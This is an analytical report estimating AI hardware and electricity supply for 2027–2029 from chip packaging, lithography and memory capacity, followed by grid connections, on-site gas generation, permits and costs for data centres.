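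Intel's alternative, EMIB, replaces the interposer with small silicon bridges that connect the chips from inside the board below. Its capacity could equal 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028. Amazon plans to use it for some Trainium3 chips from the first half of 2027, and Google for its TPU v9 from the first half of 2028. Several companies are also developing packaging on large rectangular panels, which waste less material than round wafers. NDTV reported that a joint venture between Broadcom and the Taiwanese firm Powertech could begin panel packaging in 2028.

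Chip packages are getting larger, so their number grows more slowly than the number of wafers. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap* (2026) describes packages that now cover 5.5 times the largest area a lithography machine can print in one step, and will cover 14 times that area in 2028. By area alone, a wafer has room for at most 15 of the current packages and fewer than 6 of the larger ones. If every customer moved to the largest size, TSMC could double its output of CoWoS wafers by the end of 2028 and still ship fewer packages than in 2026, although each would do far more computation.

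### Substrates, testing and server assembly

The finished package sits on a substrate, a dense multilayer board that carries power and signals. On 21 October 2026 Nvidia announced a plan to raise substrate capacity for its products 2.5-fold over three years. According to Mynavi News' *NVIDIA、AI半導体の基板生産能力を2.5倍に イビデンなど6社と供給体制強化* (2026), Taiwan's Unimicron starts adding capacity in the second quarter of 2027 and reaches its planned level by mid-2028, while Japan's Ibiden wants to triple the capacity of its Ono plant, with the first new lines starting in early 2028. In November Nvidia also agreed with Kinsus, another Taiwanese maker, to expand dedicated capacity more than 3.5-fold by the third quarter of 2028.

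Testing is quicker to expand. Nvidia expects test capacity for its chips to double in 2027. It is paying the Taiwanese company KYEC $1.1 billion in advance, and KYEC plans to start volume testing in Singapore in February 2027 and in the United States that April. SPIL also aims to expand its capacity for optical engines, which carry data between chips as light. It is targeting a 15-fold increase by mid-2027 and a further doubling by the end of 2028.

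Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron then assemble the servers. In June 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly books entire server plant capacity through 2026* reported that Nvidia had reserved the whole output of a Wistron plant until the end of 2026. Wistron was preparing a second plant in a neighbouring building it had acquired from a textile company. Server assembly seldom limits output for long, partly because assemblers can expand into existing buildings like this one and chip factories can't.

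| Step | Planned expansion | Growth a year | Time needed to add capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines shipped | 65 in 2026 to 110 in 2028 | 30% | over a year per machine |
| 2-nanometre wafers | 2026 to 2028 | 70% | two to three years |
| CoWoS wafers | end of 2026 to end of 2028 | 30 to 41% | at least seven to nine months |
| Substrates for Nvidia | 2.5-fold in three years | 36% | up to two years |
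| Testing for Nvidia | double in 2027 | 100% | four to six months |

The trend line requires AI's electricity use to grow about 80% a year, and only testing capacity expands faster. So far AI has made up the difference by taking capacity from phones and PCs. By the end of 2027, it will have taken most of the capacity on N3, at least.

### Converting the 2027 forecast into gigawatts

DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese research firm, has published the most detailed forecast for 2027, which UDN's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍* summarises. The firm expects shipments of 26 million high-end accelerators for cloud data centres. TSMC would package 85.8% of them, or 22.3 million, and its customers would need 2.165 million CoWoS wafers, an average of 180,000 a month. That is about ten accelerators per wafer, or slightly more, since some of the wafers are for server processors.

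Broadcom and MediaTek, which both work with Google on TPUs, would together need 393,000 of those wafers. At ten chips per wafer, that is about 4 million chips, compared with 3.2 million a year at Broadcom's pace in the third quarter of 2026. Smaller packages would raise the chip count.

The wafer figure describes demand, and TSMC may not be able to meet it. If capacity rises steadily from 130,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to between 180,000 and 200,000 a year later, TSMC can process 1.86 to 1.98 million wafers in 2027. That is 9 to 14% less than its customers want and would reduce the total to about 23 or 24 million accelerators.

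Converting chip counts into power requires assumptions about the mix of chips. CoWoS-L, the version that Nvidia uses for Blackwell and Rubin, accounts for 14.2 million of the 26 million chips (54.6%). The table counts all of these as Nvidia GPUs, half Blackwell and half Rubin, although AMD will use some of this capacity. The power estimates are based on the assumptions that Blackwell and other companies' chips draw 1,000 watts each, that Rubin chips draw 1,800, and that accelerators use 40% of a site's electricity.

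A Blackwell GPU counts as about 2.4 H100-equivalents. A TPUv7, which represents all the other chips, counts as 2.3. Rubin is harder to convert because Patel's figure for its 16-bit speed implies about 5 H100-equivalents, while the efficiency trend used in the earlier estimate for a gigawatt of Rubin implies 8.5.

| Chips in 2027 | Number | Facility power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Blackwell | 7.1 million | 18 GW | 17 million |
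| Nvidia Rubin | 7.1 million | 32 GW | 35 to 60 million |
| Google, Amazon, AMD and others | 11.8 million | 30 GW | 27 million |
| Total | 26 million | 80 GW | 80 to 105 million |

Eighty gigawatts is almost certainly too high. At $38 billion per gigawatt, it would cost $3 trillion, while AI investment in 2026 was approaching $1 trillion. Two other calculations give much lower results.

One forecast is based on wafers. Dylan Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin systems needs 55,000 N3 wafers. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested 150,000 wafers a month as a rough figure for TSMC's N3 capacity. If AI gets 86% of that, it has 1.55 million wafers in 2027, enough for 28 GW of Rubin systems. Blackwell, which TSMC makes on an older process, would add the 18 GW in the table, for a total of 46 GW.

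The other estimate is based on revenue. Nvidia's actual and forecast revenue for its fiscal year 2027, which ends in January 2027, totals about $424 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that the company expects 75% growth the following year. If each dollar of AI hardware continues to add the same electricity demand and other suppliers grow at Nvidia's rate, annual additions would rise from 28 GW in 2026 to 49 GW the next year. Nvidia also plans to raise prices, so the increase in power would be somewhat smaller.

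A total of 45 to 50 GW for 2027 is therefore easier to defend than 80 GW, and it matches the trend line. The gap could mean that many of the 26 million chips are small, that chips draw less than their rated power, or that DIGITIMES has counted orders nobody can fill. If the chips only draw less power, total computing capacity stays at 80 to 105 million H100-equivalents, but if there are fewer or smaller chips, it drops to perhaps 45 to 65 million. The trend line requires about 75 million.

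### Signs of shortage in late 2026

New orders for Nvidia's B300, the strongest Blackwell chip, take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive. New orders for the GB300, which combines the GPU with a processor, take 14 to 26 weeks. eTeknix's *New NVIDIA B300 Chip Orders Face Up to 40-Week Delays* attributes these figures to the Taiwanese newspaper China Times, which relied on unnamed people in the supply chain. Earlier orders were still arriving on schedule. Part of the delay may come from factories switching to Rubin, Blackwell's successor, so these delivery times are only moderate evidence of a general shortage.

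Nvidia's own statements are stronger evidence. In August, its customers' forecasts suggested demand would double in the next year, but Nvidia thought its suppliers could support only about 70% growth, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* (2026). Nvidia raised its estimate to 75% in November after securing more capacity.

Nvidia has also promised its suppliers a great deal of money. Its supply commitments rose from $119 billion in April to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October, mostly because of multiyear contracts for memory. They fall due as follows:

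| Nvidia's fiscal year | Approximate period | Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of 2027 | to January 2027 | $69 billion |
| 2028 | to January 2028 | $203 billion |
| 2029 | to January 2029 | $92 billion |
| 2030 and later | from early 2029 | $26 billion |

Nvidia's growth forecast implies revenue of about $740 billion in fiscal 2028. At its expected gross margin of 72 to 73%, producing those goods would cost $200 to $207 billion, almost exactly what it has committed for that year. Nvidia therefore appears to have contracted for nearly everything it plans to sell in 2027. Its commitments for 2028 are less than half as large, and those for 2029 are small, so they are little help in forecasting supply late in the window.

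The same pressure appears in prices. On 1 December, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that several suppliers were raising prices almost every quarter and that Nvidia was absorbing part of the increase. UDN's *輝達載板需求看五年以上 欣興、景碩明年接力開出新產能* also reports that Nvidia's short-term priority is to secure wafers, packaging and memory. It can order substrates more than five years ahead because every generation of chips will need them, including Rubin Ultra, next on its schedule, and Feynman in 2028.

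Chipmakers, including memory makers, expect the shortage to last. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in October that its largest customers had concluded that demand for their chips would exceed supply through at least 2028. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) adds that memory makers bought 46% of ASML's new equipment by value that quarter, and that ASML expected its memory-related sales to grow about 75% in 2026. These purchases support the prediction, since companies would have little reason to buy so many machines if they expected the shortage to end soon. The shortage will eventually end as the machines add capacity.

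### Which step limits output in each year

Most estimates for 2027 identify N3 wafers as the main constraint. According to The Decoder, SemiAnalysis argued in March 2026 that TSMC had underestimated demand for years and could not build enough capacity for at least two more years. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in January that cloud companies saw its chips as their bottleneck and had planned their power supply years earlier. The broker quoted by UDN expected TSMC's supply in 2027 to be 15 to 20% below demand. Memory and packaging are nearly as scarce. *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026) reported in July that Wei considered CoWoS still in very short supply.

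Views differ more for 2028. Memory plants now under construction will have barely started production, and the chipmakers Fouquet quoted expect shortages to last all year. Average CoWoS capacity should grow 30 to 40% from 2027. If additions of AI hardware grew at the same rate, they would rise from 45–50 GW in 2027 to 60–70 GW in 2028, well below the 80 GW on the trend line. Intel and ASE could make up some of the difference.

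Patel expects lithography machines to limit chip production starting in 2028 or 2029. About 20 of the roughly 70 layers on an N3 wafer need EUV light, so the 55,000 N3 wafers for one gigawatt of AI hardware require 1.1 million passes through EUV machines. The other chips and the memory bring the total to about 2 million passes. A machine that exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time can make about 590,000 passes a year, so producing one gigawatt of hardware a year takes roughly three and a half machines.

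In early 2026 chipmakers had 250 to 300 EUV machines. Adding ASML's planned output to the middle of that range shows how hard the trend line would press on them:

| Year | EUV machines at the start | AI hardware if they made nothing else | Share needed for the trend line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 340 | 97 GW | 46% |
| 2028 | 425 | 121 GW | 66% |
| 2029 | 535 | 153 GW | 95% |

In 2029 almost every EUV machine in the world would have to make AI chips, leaving almost no capacity for phones, PCs and ordinary servers. If half of the machines' time went to AI chips, AI could add 61 GW in 2028 and 76 GW in 2029. The 2028 figure is close to the estimate based on packaging, although the two calculations share almost no inputs.

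Patel thinks ASML can't expand much faster. Each machine needs about 18 precision mirrors. Zeiss, the main supplier, makes them in small numbers with perhaps fewer than a thousand specialists. ASML has said it depends on more than ten thousand suppliers, and many have not planned for growth on the scale AI companies want. But the incentive to expand is enormous, since machines worth about $1.2 billion support a gigawatt of data centre capacity that costs $50 billion.

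The estimate has already proved too low in one respect. In March Patel expected ASML to make about 80 machines in 2027 and slightly more than 100 a year by 2030, even with very aggressive expansion. ASML now plans 110 in 2028. Fouquet also says that suppliers, including Zeiss, aren't limiting ASML. Patel's calculation leaves out improvements in the machines, and newer models process wafers faster. These factors could delay the limit by a year or two, but they don't remove it.

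Dwarkesh Patel suggested getting around the limit by using TSMC's older 7-nanometre process, which made the A100 and has a lot of capacity. A modern design on that process might be only a few times slower. Dylan Patel replied that raw speed understates the loss, because large models run on many chips at once and data moves at least ten times faster within a chip than between chips. At one common serving speed, Blackwell runs some models about 20 times as fast as the older Hopper, although its peak arithmetic speed is only two or three times higher.

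However, that example partly supports the suggestion. TSMC makes Hopper and Blackwell on the same process, so the gain came from better design and networking, and designers could bring some of it to older processes. Dylan Patel accepts that companies might try this if computing became valuable enough to justify the extra cost and electricity.

### China's separate supply

China has no access to EUV machines, so it makes its most advanced chips with older equipment. According to Patel, all of its 7- and 14-nanometre production still relies on ASML's deep ultraviolet machines, which it can import in large numbers. China accounted for 23% of ASML's equipment sales in the third quarter of 2026. Huawei compensates for its weaker processors by joining two of them in one package.

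HBM is a further obstacle. The United States extended its export controls to cover it in December 2024, so Chinese designers depend on stockpiles and on domestic memory makers that are still learning to produce it. Direct sales of American accelerators add little to China's supply. NVIDIA (2026) assumed no revenue from data-centre computing products in China for the quarter to October or the following quarter.

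Patel expects China to make its own deep ultraviolet machines by 2030, on the order of 100 a year compared with the hundreds ASML makes now. He thinks it will also have working extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines by then, but not many. ASML took five to seven years to get from a working EUV machine to mass production. Chinese factories are therefore unlikely to add much to the world's supply of advanced accelerators before 2030, though they matter a great deal to Chinese laboratories. If AI progresses slowly, Patel sees no reason why China couldn't catch up in the 2030s.

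### Sources of error in factory counts

A customer that expects to receive only part of an order has a reason to ask for more than it needs, or to order from two suppliers and cancel one. Total demand then looks larger than it is. Prepayments and non-cancellable orders limit this, and ASML now asks for large down payments. But these protections are strongest for Nvidia and ASML, and weaker for the buyers further down the chain whose requests make up the forecasts.

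Suppliers can err in the opposite direction by planning too little capacity. Patel says each company in the supply chain builds somewhat less than its customer asks for, because earlier booms ended badly. By the time an AI laboratory's order reaches a company that makes mirrors or chemicals, the planned increase may be half of what the laboratory wanted. Chipmakers have underestimated AI demand for several years, so planning too little has probably been the larger error so far.

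Yield, the share of finished products that work, is another weak point. TSMC says more than 98% of its current large packages work. Packages more than twice that size will be harder to make, and one failed package can waste several processors and a dozen or more stacks of memory. Each five-percentage-point drop in yield would remove about 1.1 million accelerators from the 22.3 million that DIGITIMES expects TSMC to package in 2027.

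AI accelerators also compete for factory capacity with other products that a count may leave out. Server processors have begun to use advanced packaging. Demand from ASE's and Amkor's customers should reach 466,000 CoWoS-like wafers in 2027, 5.5 times the 2026 level, largely because of two new processors from AMD and Nvidia. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley expects such processors to reduce Nvidia's share of TSMC's packaging in 2027. Epoch AI calculates the wafers and memory that AI chips consume, but only for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon.

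Much of the information comes from unnamed sources. TSMC, the memory makers and their customers keep allocations secret, and the people who leak them may work for suppliers that benefit from appearing busy. Estimates that agree may all rest on the same source. The estimates for CoWoS at the end of 2028 differ by 18%, which is probably less than the true uncertainty.

Forecasts built from factory capacity also hold only if buyers will pay for the chips and have data centres with enough power to run them. Janardan Menon, an analyst at Jefferies, told Khaleej Times that investors doubted the very high expectations for ASML in 2028 and 2029, and that orders could fall if data centres struggle to get financing or power.

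## Power forecasts built from grids, generators and connection queues

The chip estimates in the previous section imply 45 to 50 GW of new AI data centres in 2027 and 60 to 70 GW in 2028. Discussions of whether those sites can get electricity often mix up three quantities. Forecast demand is the power analysts expect data centres to need by a given date. The connection queue is the power developers have requested from grid operators. Deliverable power is what power stations, transmission lines and on-site generators can supply by that date.

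By January 2026, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, had requests to connect more than 230 GW of large new loads. The most power its grid has ever delivered at once is 85 GW.

### What connection queues measure

The Texas queue stood at 63 GW in December 2024 and 130 GW four months later, and about three-quarters of the earlier total came from data centres. It grew this fast partly because asking costs little. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, describe a market in which developers could prepare a credible site for a few million dollars at most and turn a quick profit. A company that wants one campus can also apply in several places and build wherever it gets power first. (The authors work for SemiAnalysis, which sells data on power equipment and so benefits from interest in this market.)

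Other countries have similar queues. In Britain, 140 proposed data centres would together need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's peak demand, according to the IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Worldwide, more than 2,500 GW of projects are waiting in connection queues, according to *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*, from the International Energy Agency (IEA). That total includes wind farms, solar farms and batteries as well as data centres, so it does not measure demand.

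Long queues also delay serious projects, because the grid operator has to study how each request would affect its network. Many operators now ask for larger deposits, set deadlines or connect whichever project is ready first.

Permits can be misleading in the same way. Holbrook and colleagues found that the developer of a 560 MW fuel-cell plant in Texas paid a $900 fee and received a permit within four weeks. The permit confirmed that the equipment would meet emission rules, but the developer did not need a tenant, financing or a gas supply to get it. The developer of another Texas campus has applied for a permit covering 5,230 MW of generators but has a contract for only enough gas to run about 750 MW.

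### How much power data centres will need

The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, estimates that data centres of all kinds have a capacity of about 120 GW. It forecasts another 120 GW by the end of the decade, about three-quarters of it for AI, according to TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030* (2026). That would be about 90 GW of new AI capacity.

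The agency also expects data centres to use 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2030, twice as much as now. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the IEA had already lowered this forecast because of shortages of advanced packaging, memory and power equipment.

Dividing annual consumption by the hours in a year gives average power use, which understates capacity. Consumption of 1,000 TWh a year averages 114 GW, less than half of the 240 GW of capacity expected by then. Capacity is higher because operators fill new buildings gradually, keep spare equipment in case of failures and seldom run everything at full load.

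TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı* explains that the IEA bases these forecasts on annual shipments of AI servers. The agency's earlier 2026 projection, for 950 TWh in 2030, assumed that accelerator shipments would grow 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030, or 17% a year. The industry would then be adding about 20 GW of AI servers a year by 2030, not counting cooling. But the sales estimates earlier in this report imply that chip sales had already reached roughly that rate in 2026, adding about 28 GW of facility power, or 20 to 23 GW without cooling.

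Part of the difference comes from memory supply. The IEA cites analysts who think that production of high-bandwidth memory can support at most 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027, or 30 to 35 GW including cooling. If the previous section's higher estimate for 2027 is right, the industry will have sold enough chips by about the autumn of 2028 to use the IEA's 90 GW. The IEA's forecast mostly reflects a cautious forecast of chip supply, so it shouldn't count as independent evidence that power will run short.

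Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projects that data centres will use 11.8% of US electricity in 2030. Its scenarios range from 9.5% to 15.3%, depending on equipment shipments and power use, according to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Projects 32-Gigawatt U.S. Data Center Power Gap by 2028* (2026). The central projection equals 56 GW, with a range of 45 to 73 GW, if total generation stays at its 2023 average of 477 GW. These gigawatt figures would be higher if total consumption grew.

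### The projected American shortfall

In October 2026, Morgan Stanley estimated that American data centre developers could be 32 GW short of power by 2028. That is 34% of what they need, which implies a need of about 94 GW and a supply of about 62 GW. The calculation already includes possible power from gas turbines, fuel cells and nuclear plants. By 2029 the gap could reach 72 GW.

| Projection | Area and date | What the number covers | Figure |
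|---|---|---|---|
| IEA, capacity | World, end of the decade | All data centres | about 240 GW, including 90 GW of new AI capacity |
| IEA, consumption | World, 2030 | All data centres, annual use | 1,000 TWh, or 114 GW on average |
| Berkeley Lab | United States, 2030 | All data centres, share of electricity used | 9.5 to 15.3% |
| Morgan Stanley | United States, 2028 | Developers' need minus expected supply | 32 GW |
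| Morgan Stanley | United States, 2029 | Developers' need minus expected supply | 72 GW |

A shortfall is the difference between two forecasts, so an error in either can change it a great deal. The chip estimates give a rough check on demand. All the AI chips sold by the end of 2026 need about 55 GW of facility power, and the expected output of 2027 and 2028 brings the total to 160 to 175 GW. If the United States keeps half of the chips, it needs 80 to 88 GW, which is 18 to 26 GW more than the supply Morgan Stanley forecasts (62 GW). That shortfall is somewhat smaller than the bank's figure but still serious. The comparison is loose because the bank's total may include ordinary data centres.

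The 2029 figure is harder to reconcile with chip supply. The gap can widen by 40 GW in a year only if demand grows by 40 GW more than supply. That is possible on the trend line, which would have the United States add about 72 GW of demand in 2029. But a shortage of lithography machines may limit additions to about 76 GW worldwide that year. The American half would be 38 GW, so the gap couldn't widen by 40 GW even if the country added no power supply.

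A shortage of power would also affect chip sales. Morgan Stanley warns that customers who can't switch on new hardware might delay deliveries or cancel orders. It lists makers of memory, optical and power-management parts among the most exposed.

### Waiting for the grid

Most data centre developers prefer a grid connection. Large industrial users pay as little as $60 per megawatt-hour (MWh) in states such as Louisiana and Texas, and all customers share the grid's spare power stations. But in many places a connection can take five to ten years, while a data centre takes one or two years to build.

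Transmission lines take the longest to build. A renewable power plant takes one to five years to complete, and transmission work can take three to five times as long, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026). Transformers, which change the voltage between the lines and the site, take another two to three years to arrive. Holbrook and colleagues expect the American grid to run out of power and spare capacity in 2028.

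Flexible demand could shorten the wait for a grid connection. Utilities build enough capacity to meet peak demand, which lasts only a few hours a year, and much of it is unused the rest of the time. A data centre that agrees to cut its demand in those hours can use existing lines and power stations. The IEA estimates that flexible connections, together with regulatory reform and better grid technology, could make room for up to 1,600 of the 2,500 GW in connection queues worldwide. Pausing a site for 50 hours a year would reduce its computing by about 0.6%, a small loss compared with the benefit of starting a year or two earlier.

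In one such deal, in Freestone County, Texas, a 760 MW data centre will take power directly from a 1,099 MW gas plant that remains connected to the grid. Under ERCOT's conditions, the data centre must reduce its demand or switch to backup power within 30 minutes of an instruction, and the plant must return its full output to the grid. A site with its own generators can request less grid power than its full demand. In an example from Holbrook and colleagues, the operator of a 1,000 MW data centre with 1,200 MW of generators requests only 250 MW from the grid. If every generator failed, the site would have to get the other 750 MW elsewhere or cut its demand by that amount.

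Developers can also avoid the connection queue by using former cryptocurrency mines, because large mines already have grid connections. A mine's owner can rent the site to an AI company or convert it. AI servers need much better cooling, networking and backup power than mining machines, so the developer may have to replace most of the building. Each site can be converted only once, and the total capacity is limited to the connections miners already hold.

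### Generating power on site

Developers who can't wait for a grid connection are building their own power plants, usually fuelled by natural gas. The industry calls this behind-the-meter power, because the generators sit on the customer's side of the electricity meter. Some sites never connect to the grid, while others use their generators until they are connected and then keep them as backup.

Three main kinds of equipment generate electricity from gas. Gas turbines work like jet engines and range from tens of megawatts (MW) to roughly 400 MW. Reciprocating engines, which burn gas in cylinders like a car engine, produce 0.5 to 20 MW each, so a large site needs hundreds. Fuel cells use a chemical reaction without a flame.

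Estimates of how much on-site power is coming differ by a factor of ten or more, mainly because they describe different stages:

| Stage | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Gas plants planned for US data centres, August 2026 | about 180 GW |
| Data centres planning their own power | about 90 GW at 59 sites |
| Generators under firm order for AI data centres | 75 GW |
| On-site gas likely to power data centres by 2030 | 15 to 27 GW |
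| US computing hardware on behind-the-meter power, end of 2026 | about 3 GW of IT power |

The 180 GW figure is an IEA count. The 90 GW figure comes from the research firm Cleanview, as reported in Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026). The figures for orders and running capacity are from Holbrook and colleagues, and the 2030 forecast is from the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*.

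The 75 GW of orders conflicts less with the IEA's 15 to 27 GW than it appears to. About 20 GW of the orders were placed in the second quarter of 2026, and many turbines will come after 2030. Holbrook and colleagues also expect running capacity to at least double every year for several years. Doubling each year from 3 GW gives 24 GW of IT power at the end of 2029, or 29 to 34 GW with cooling, which is not far above the top of the IEA's range.

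A generator's rated capacity also overstates the load it can serve. Maintenance and breakdowns leave gas turbines available only 85 to 95% of the time. Suppose a site needs 1 GW and buys ten 100 MW turbines, each available 95% of the time. If they fail independently, all ten will be working only 60% of the time. With thirteen turbines, the site has full power 99.7% of the time. With fourteen, it has full power 99.96% of the time and falls short for about four hours a year. The average American grid connection works 99.93% of the time, so matching it takes about 40% more capacity than the load.

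The IEA estimates that a site needs 30 to 70% more generating capacity than its load, depending on the size and reliability of the generators. At that ratio, the 75 GW on order could serve 44 to 58 GW of load. A single broken pipeline could still stop every turbine at a site at once, unless the site keeps a second fuel.

Buyers may accept less reliability to save money. Microsoft says its Fairwater site in Atlanta can do without on-site generation and backup power for its GPUs because the local grid is dependable enough. In the example above, a site that could tolerate 27 hours a year without full power would need only thirteen turbines.

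### Turbines, engines and fuel cells

Gas turbines have the longest delivery times. The leading manufacturers can make a total of 50 to 60 GW a year, and global orders rose 70% in 2025, only partly because of data centres. American customers ordered about 54 GW that year, roughly 10% of it specifically for data centres, although utilities bought more turbines partly to serve them. The earliest delivery slots are now after 2030.

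A buyer who needs a turbine sooner can purchase someone else's place in the order queue. Holbrook and colleagues describe one slot that sold for 16% above its original price, or 46% with all costs included. Such a sale gets one data centre its power sooner but doesn't increase the world's supply of turbines. If the original buyer was a utility, new generating capacity reaches the grid later.

Engines are easier to get. An order takes 12 to 24 months, according to Avanza Energy's industry newsletter *How AI Data Centers Are Driving a $42 Billion Onsite Generation Boom*. Caterpillar is almost tripling its output of large engines from the 2024 level, and the Austrian company INNIO plans to increase its output from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW in 2030. If output rises steadily, INNIO alone would make about 22 GW from 2027 to 2029, though data centres won't get all of it. The number of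 manufacturers with large off-grid orders from data centres has risen from 12 to 22 in a year.

Fuel cells produce much less air pollution and need fewer specialised workers. Bloom Energy has nearly all the orders, and its orders for AI sites come to 3.8 GW. Avanza Energy says Bloom can install a system in 90 days, but a gigawatt would probably take longer.

On-site plants also have to cope with sudden changes in demand. Thousands of AI chips may stop at the same moment to wait for data, then start again together. One block of servers went from 6 to 30 MW in a quarter of a second, much faster than any turbine can respond. At xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis, swings of 10 to 20 MW several times a second strained the turbines so much that the company installed 150 MW of batteries. Fuel cells can't follow these swings either, so they are usually paired with supercapacitors, which store small amounts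 of energy and release it very quickly. A 2.45 GW fuel-cell campus might need about 1.6 GW of supercapacitors, while the largest existing installation has 58 MW.

The IEA expects data centres worldwide to have 20 to 25 GW of batteries by 2030. These will smooth demand and carry sites through short interruptions, but they don't generate electricity. Solar panels could generate it without gas or air permits. A small data centre in Nevada has run mainly on 12 MW of solar panels and used car batteries since June 2025, with the grid as backup. It was available 99.2% of the time over seven months. A gigawatt version would need an enormous amount of land and storage.

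### Permits, pipelines and workers

In the United States, a plant that would emit more than 250 tons of a pollutant a year if it ran at full power all year generally faces a full federal air-quality review, which can add years. At 0.10 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour, 250 MW of generators would emit 241 tons, and a gigawatt campus would be far above the limit.

State rules vary enough to affect where companies build. xAI put the power plant for Colossus 2 in Mississippi, just across the state line from the data centre in Tennessee. SemiAnalysis writes that Tennessee couldn't deliver in time. Mississippi let xAI run turbines as temporary equipment for up to a year without an air permit, and in March 2026 it approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines. Opponents are challenging the exemption for temporary equipment in federal court.

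Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico has had repeated trouble getting permits for its power supply. In November 2025 the developer applied for two gas plants, each with planned emissions just below the federal limit. One could have emitted 521 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, but the developer promised to keep it to 248.9. Regulators said they could not enforce a margin that thin, so the developer lowered the cap to 245 tons. After 7,155 public comments and a decision to hold a hearing, it withdrew both applications in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells that would emit about 37 tons. In August the state's Supreme Court halted the permit process, and in September it refused to lift the halt.

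The gas pipeline for the same site is also late. It was due in August 2026, and its builder now expects to finish it in February 2027. Holbrook and colleagues expect gas to arrive in April or May, with enough for the full 2.45 GW in mid-2028. Only 1.3 GW of that generating capacity will power IT equipment. The rest covers cooling, losses and spare units, in line with the IEA's allowance of 30 to 70%.

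Labour is scarce too. SemiAnalysis estimates that American data centre construction will be 288,000 workers short in 2027. Building large gas plants requires boilermakers, and the country has only about 10,200. Engines can be installed without boilermakers, but the work requires electricians and mechanics, who are also needed at the adjacent data centre.

### Local opposition and federal rules

Residents object to noise, pollution, water use and the risk of higher bills. In the second quarter of 2025, local opposition blocked or delayed 20 American projects worth an estimated $98 billion. Cleaner equipment can also face opposition. The city of Hilliard, Ohio, appealed against the air permit for a 72.9 MW fuel-cell plant at an Amazon data centre.

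Evidence on whether data centres raise electricity prices is mixed. According to a working paper cited by EconoTimes, the arrival of data centres between 2010 and 2024 raised American household prices by an estimated 2.1%. Tom's Hardware reports that the IEA sees no clear relationship so far between data centre growth and prices. A new data centre can lower other customers' bills if the grid has spare capacity and the site pays its share, but it can raise them if the utility has to build new lines and plants and spreads the cost over everyone.

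Federal regulators are trying to settle who pays to connect large power users to the grid. On 18 June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered six regional grid operators to justify their rules for connecting these users or propose new ones. Five had until 16 November to respond, and the sixth until 20 November. Stricter rules would shorten the queues by making speculative applications more expensive, but real projects would also have to pay more in advance.

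By late 2025, at least 37 American states offered tax incentives for data centres, and the federal government was trying to speed up permits. Opposition to data centres has therefore had more effect on where and when companies build than on whether they can. That could change if electricity bills rise sharply in several states at once.

### What each route could add by the end of 2029

| Route | Time to get power | Cost | Main limit | Plausible addition |
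|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Five to ten years in many places | From $60 per MWh in the cheapest US states | Transmission, transformers and spare generation | 70 to 80 GW worldwide |
| Gas turbines | About five years new, one or two resold | $2,200 to $2,500 per kW for an efficient plant | First new slots after 2030 | 15 to 34 GW for turbines, engines and fuel cells together |
| Engines | 12 to 24 months | About $5 billion for a full plant per GW of IT power | Permits, gas and electricians | Included above |
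| Fuel cells | Months for small systems | Often higher than engines | Little experience at gigawatt scale | About 4 GW ordered, included above |
| Batteries | Usually part of another project | Varies with hours of storage | They generate nothing | 20 to 25 GW by 2030, no net supply |
| Flexible demand | Sooner than a full connection | About 0.6% of computing for each 50 hours off | Grid operators' rules | Speeds up grid connections |
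| Converted mining sites | Depends on rebuilding | New building, existing connection | Miners' present connections | A limited, one-time supply |

The grid estimate subtracts the IEA's 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas from its 120 GW of new data centres and assumes that three-quarters of the rest will be running a year before the end of the decade. It covers ordinary data centres as well as AI ones. The IEA's server forecast looks low, so actual grid-connected capacity could be considerably higher.

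The cost estimates are roughly consistent. An efficient gas plant costs $2,200 to $2,500 per kilowatt. With 30 to 70% spare capacity and enough power for cooling, that comes to $3.4 billion to $6 billion per gigawatt of IT power. The $5 billion that Holbrook and colleagues give for a typical off-grid plant falls within that range.

### Can AI companies buy their way out?

Many analysts expect electricity to stop or sharply slow the growth of AI. Epoch AI's 2024 study ranked power ahead of chips as a limit. In December 2025, however, Epoch AI researchers argued that power was a small share of the total cost of AI computing, so companies could pay more for faster sources of power.

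More than tripling the price of electricity raises the total annual cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre by only about 11%. The data centre costs $38 billion, or $7.6 billion a year spread over five years. If it draws 70% of its capacity on average, it uses 6.1 TWh a year, which costs about $370 million at the cheap grid price of $60 per MWh. The IEA estimates that on-site gas power can cost $180 to $220 per MWh where turbines are unreliable. At $200, the annual electricity bill is $1.2 billion.

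Waiting for the grid can cost much more. Five years of the more expensive power would add $4.3 billion, as much as leaving the $38 billion site idle for about seven months. A company that already has its chips and expects to wait a year or more for the grid would do better to build its own plant.

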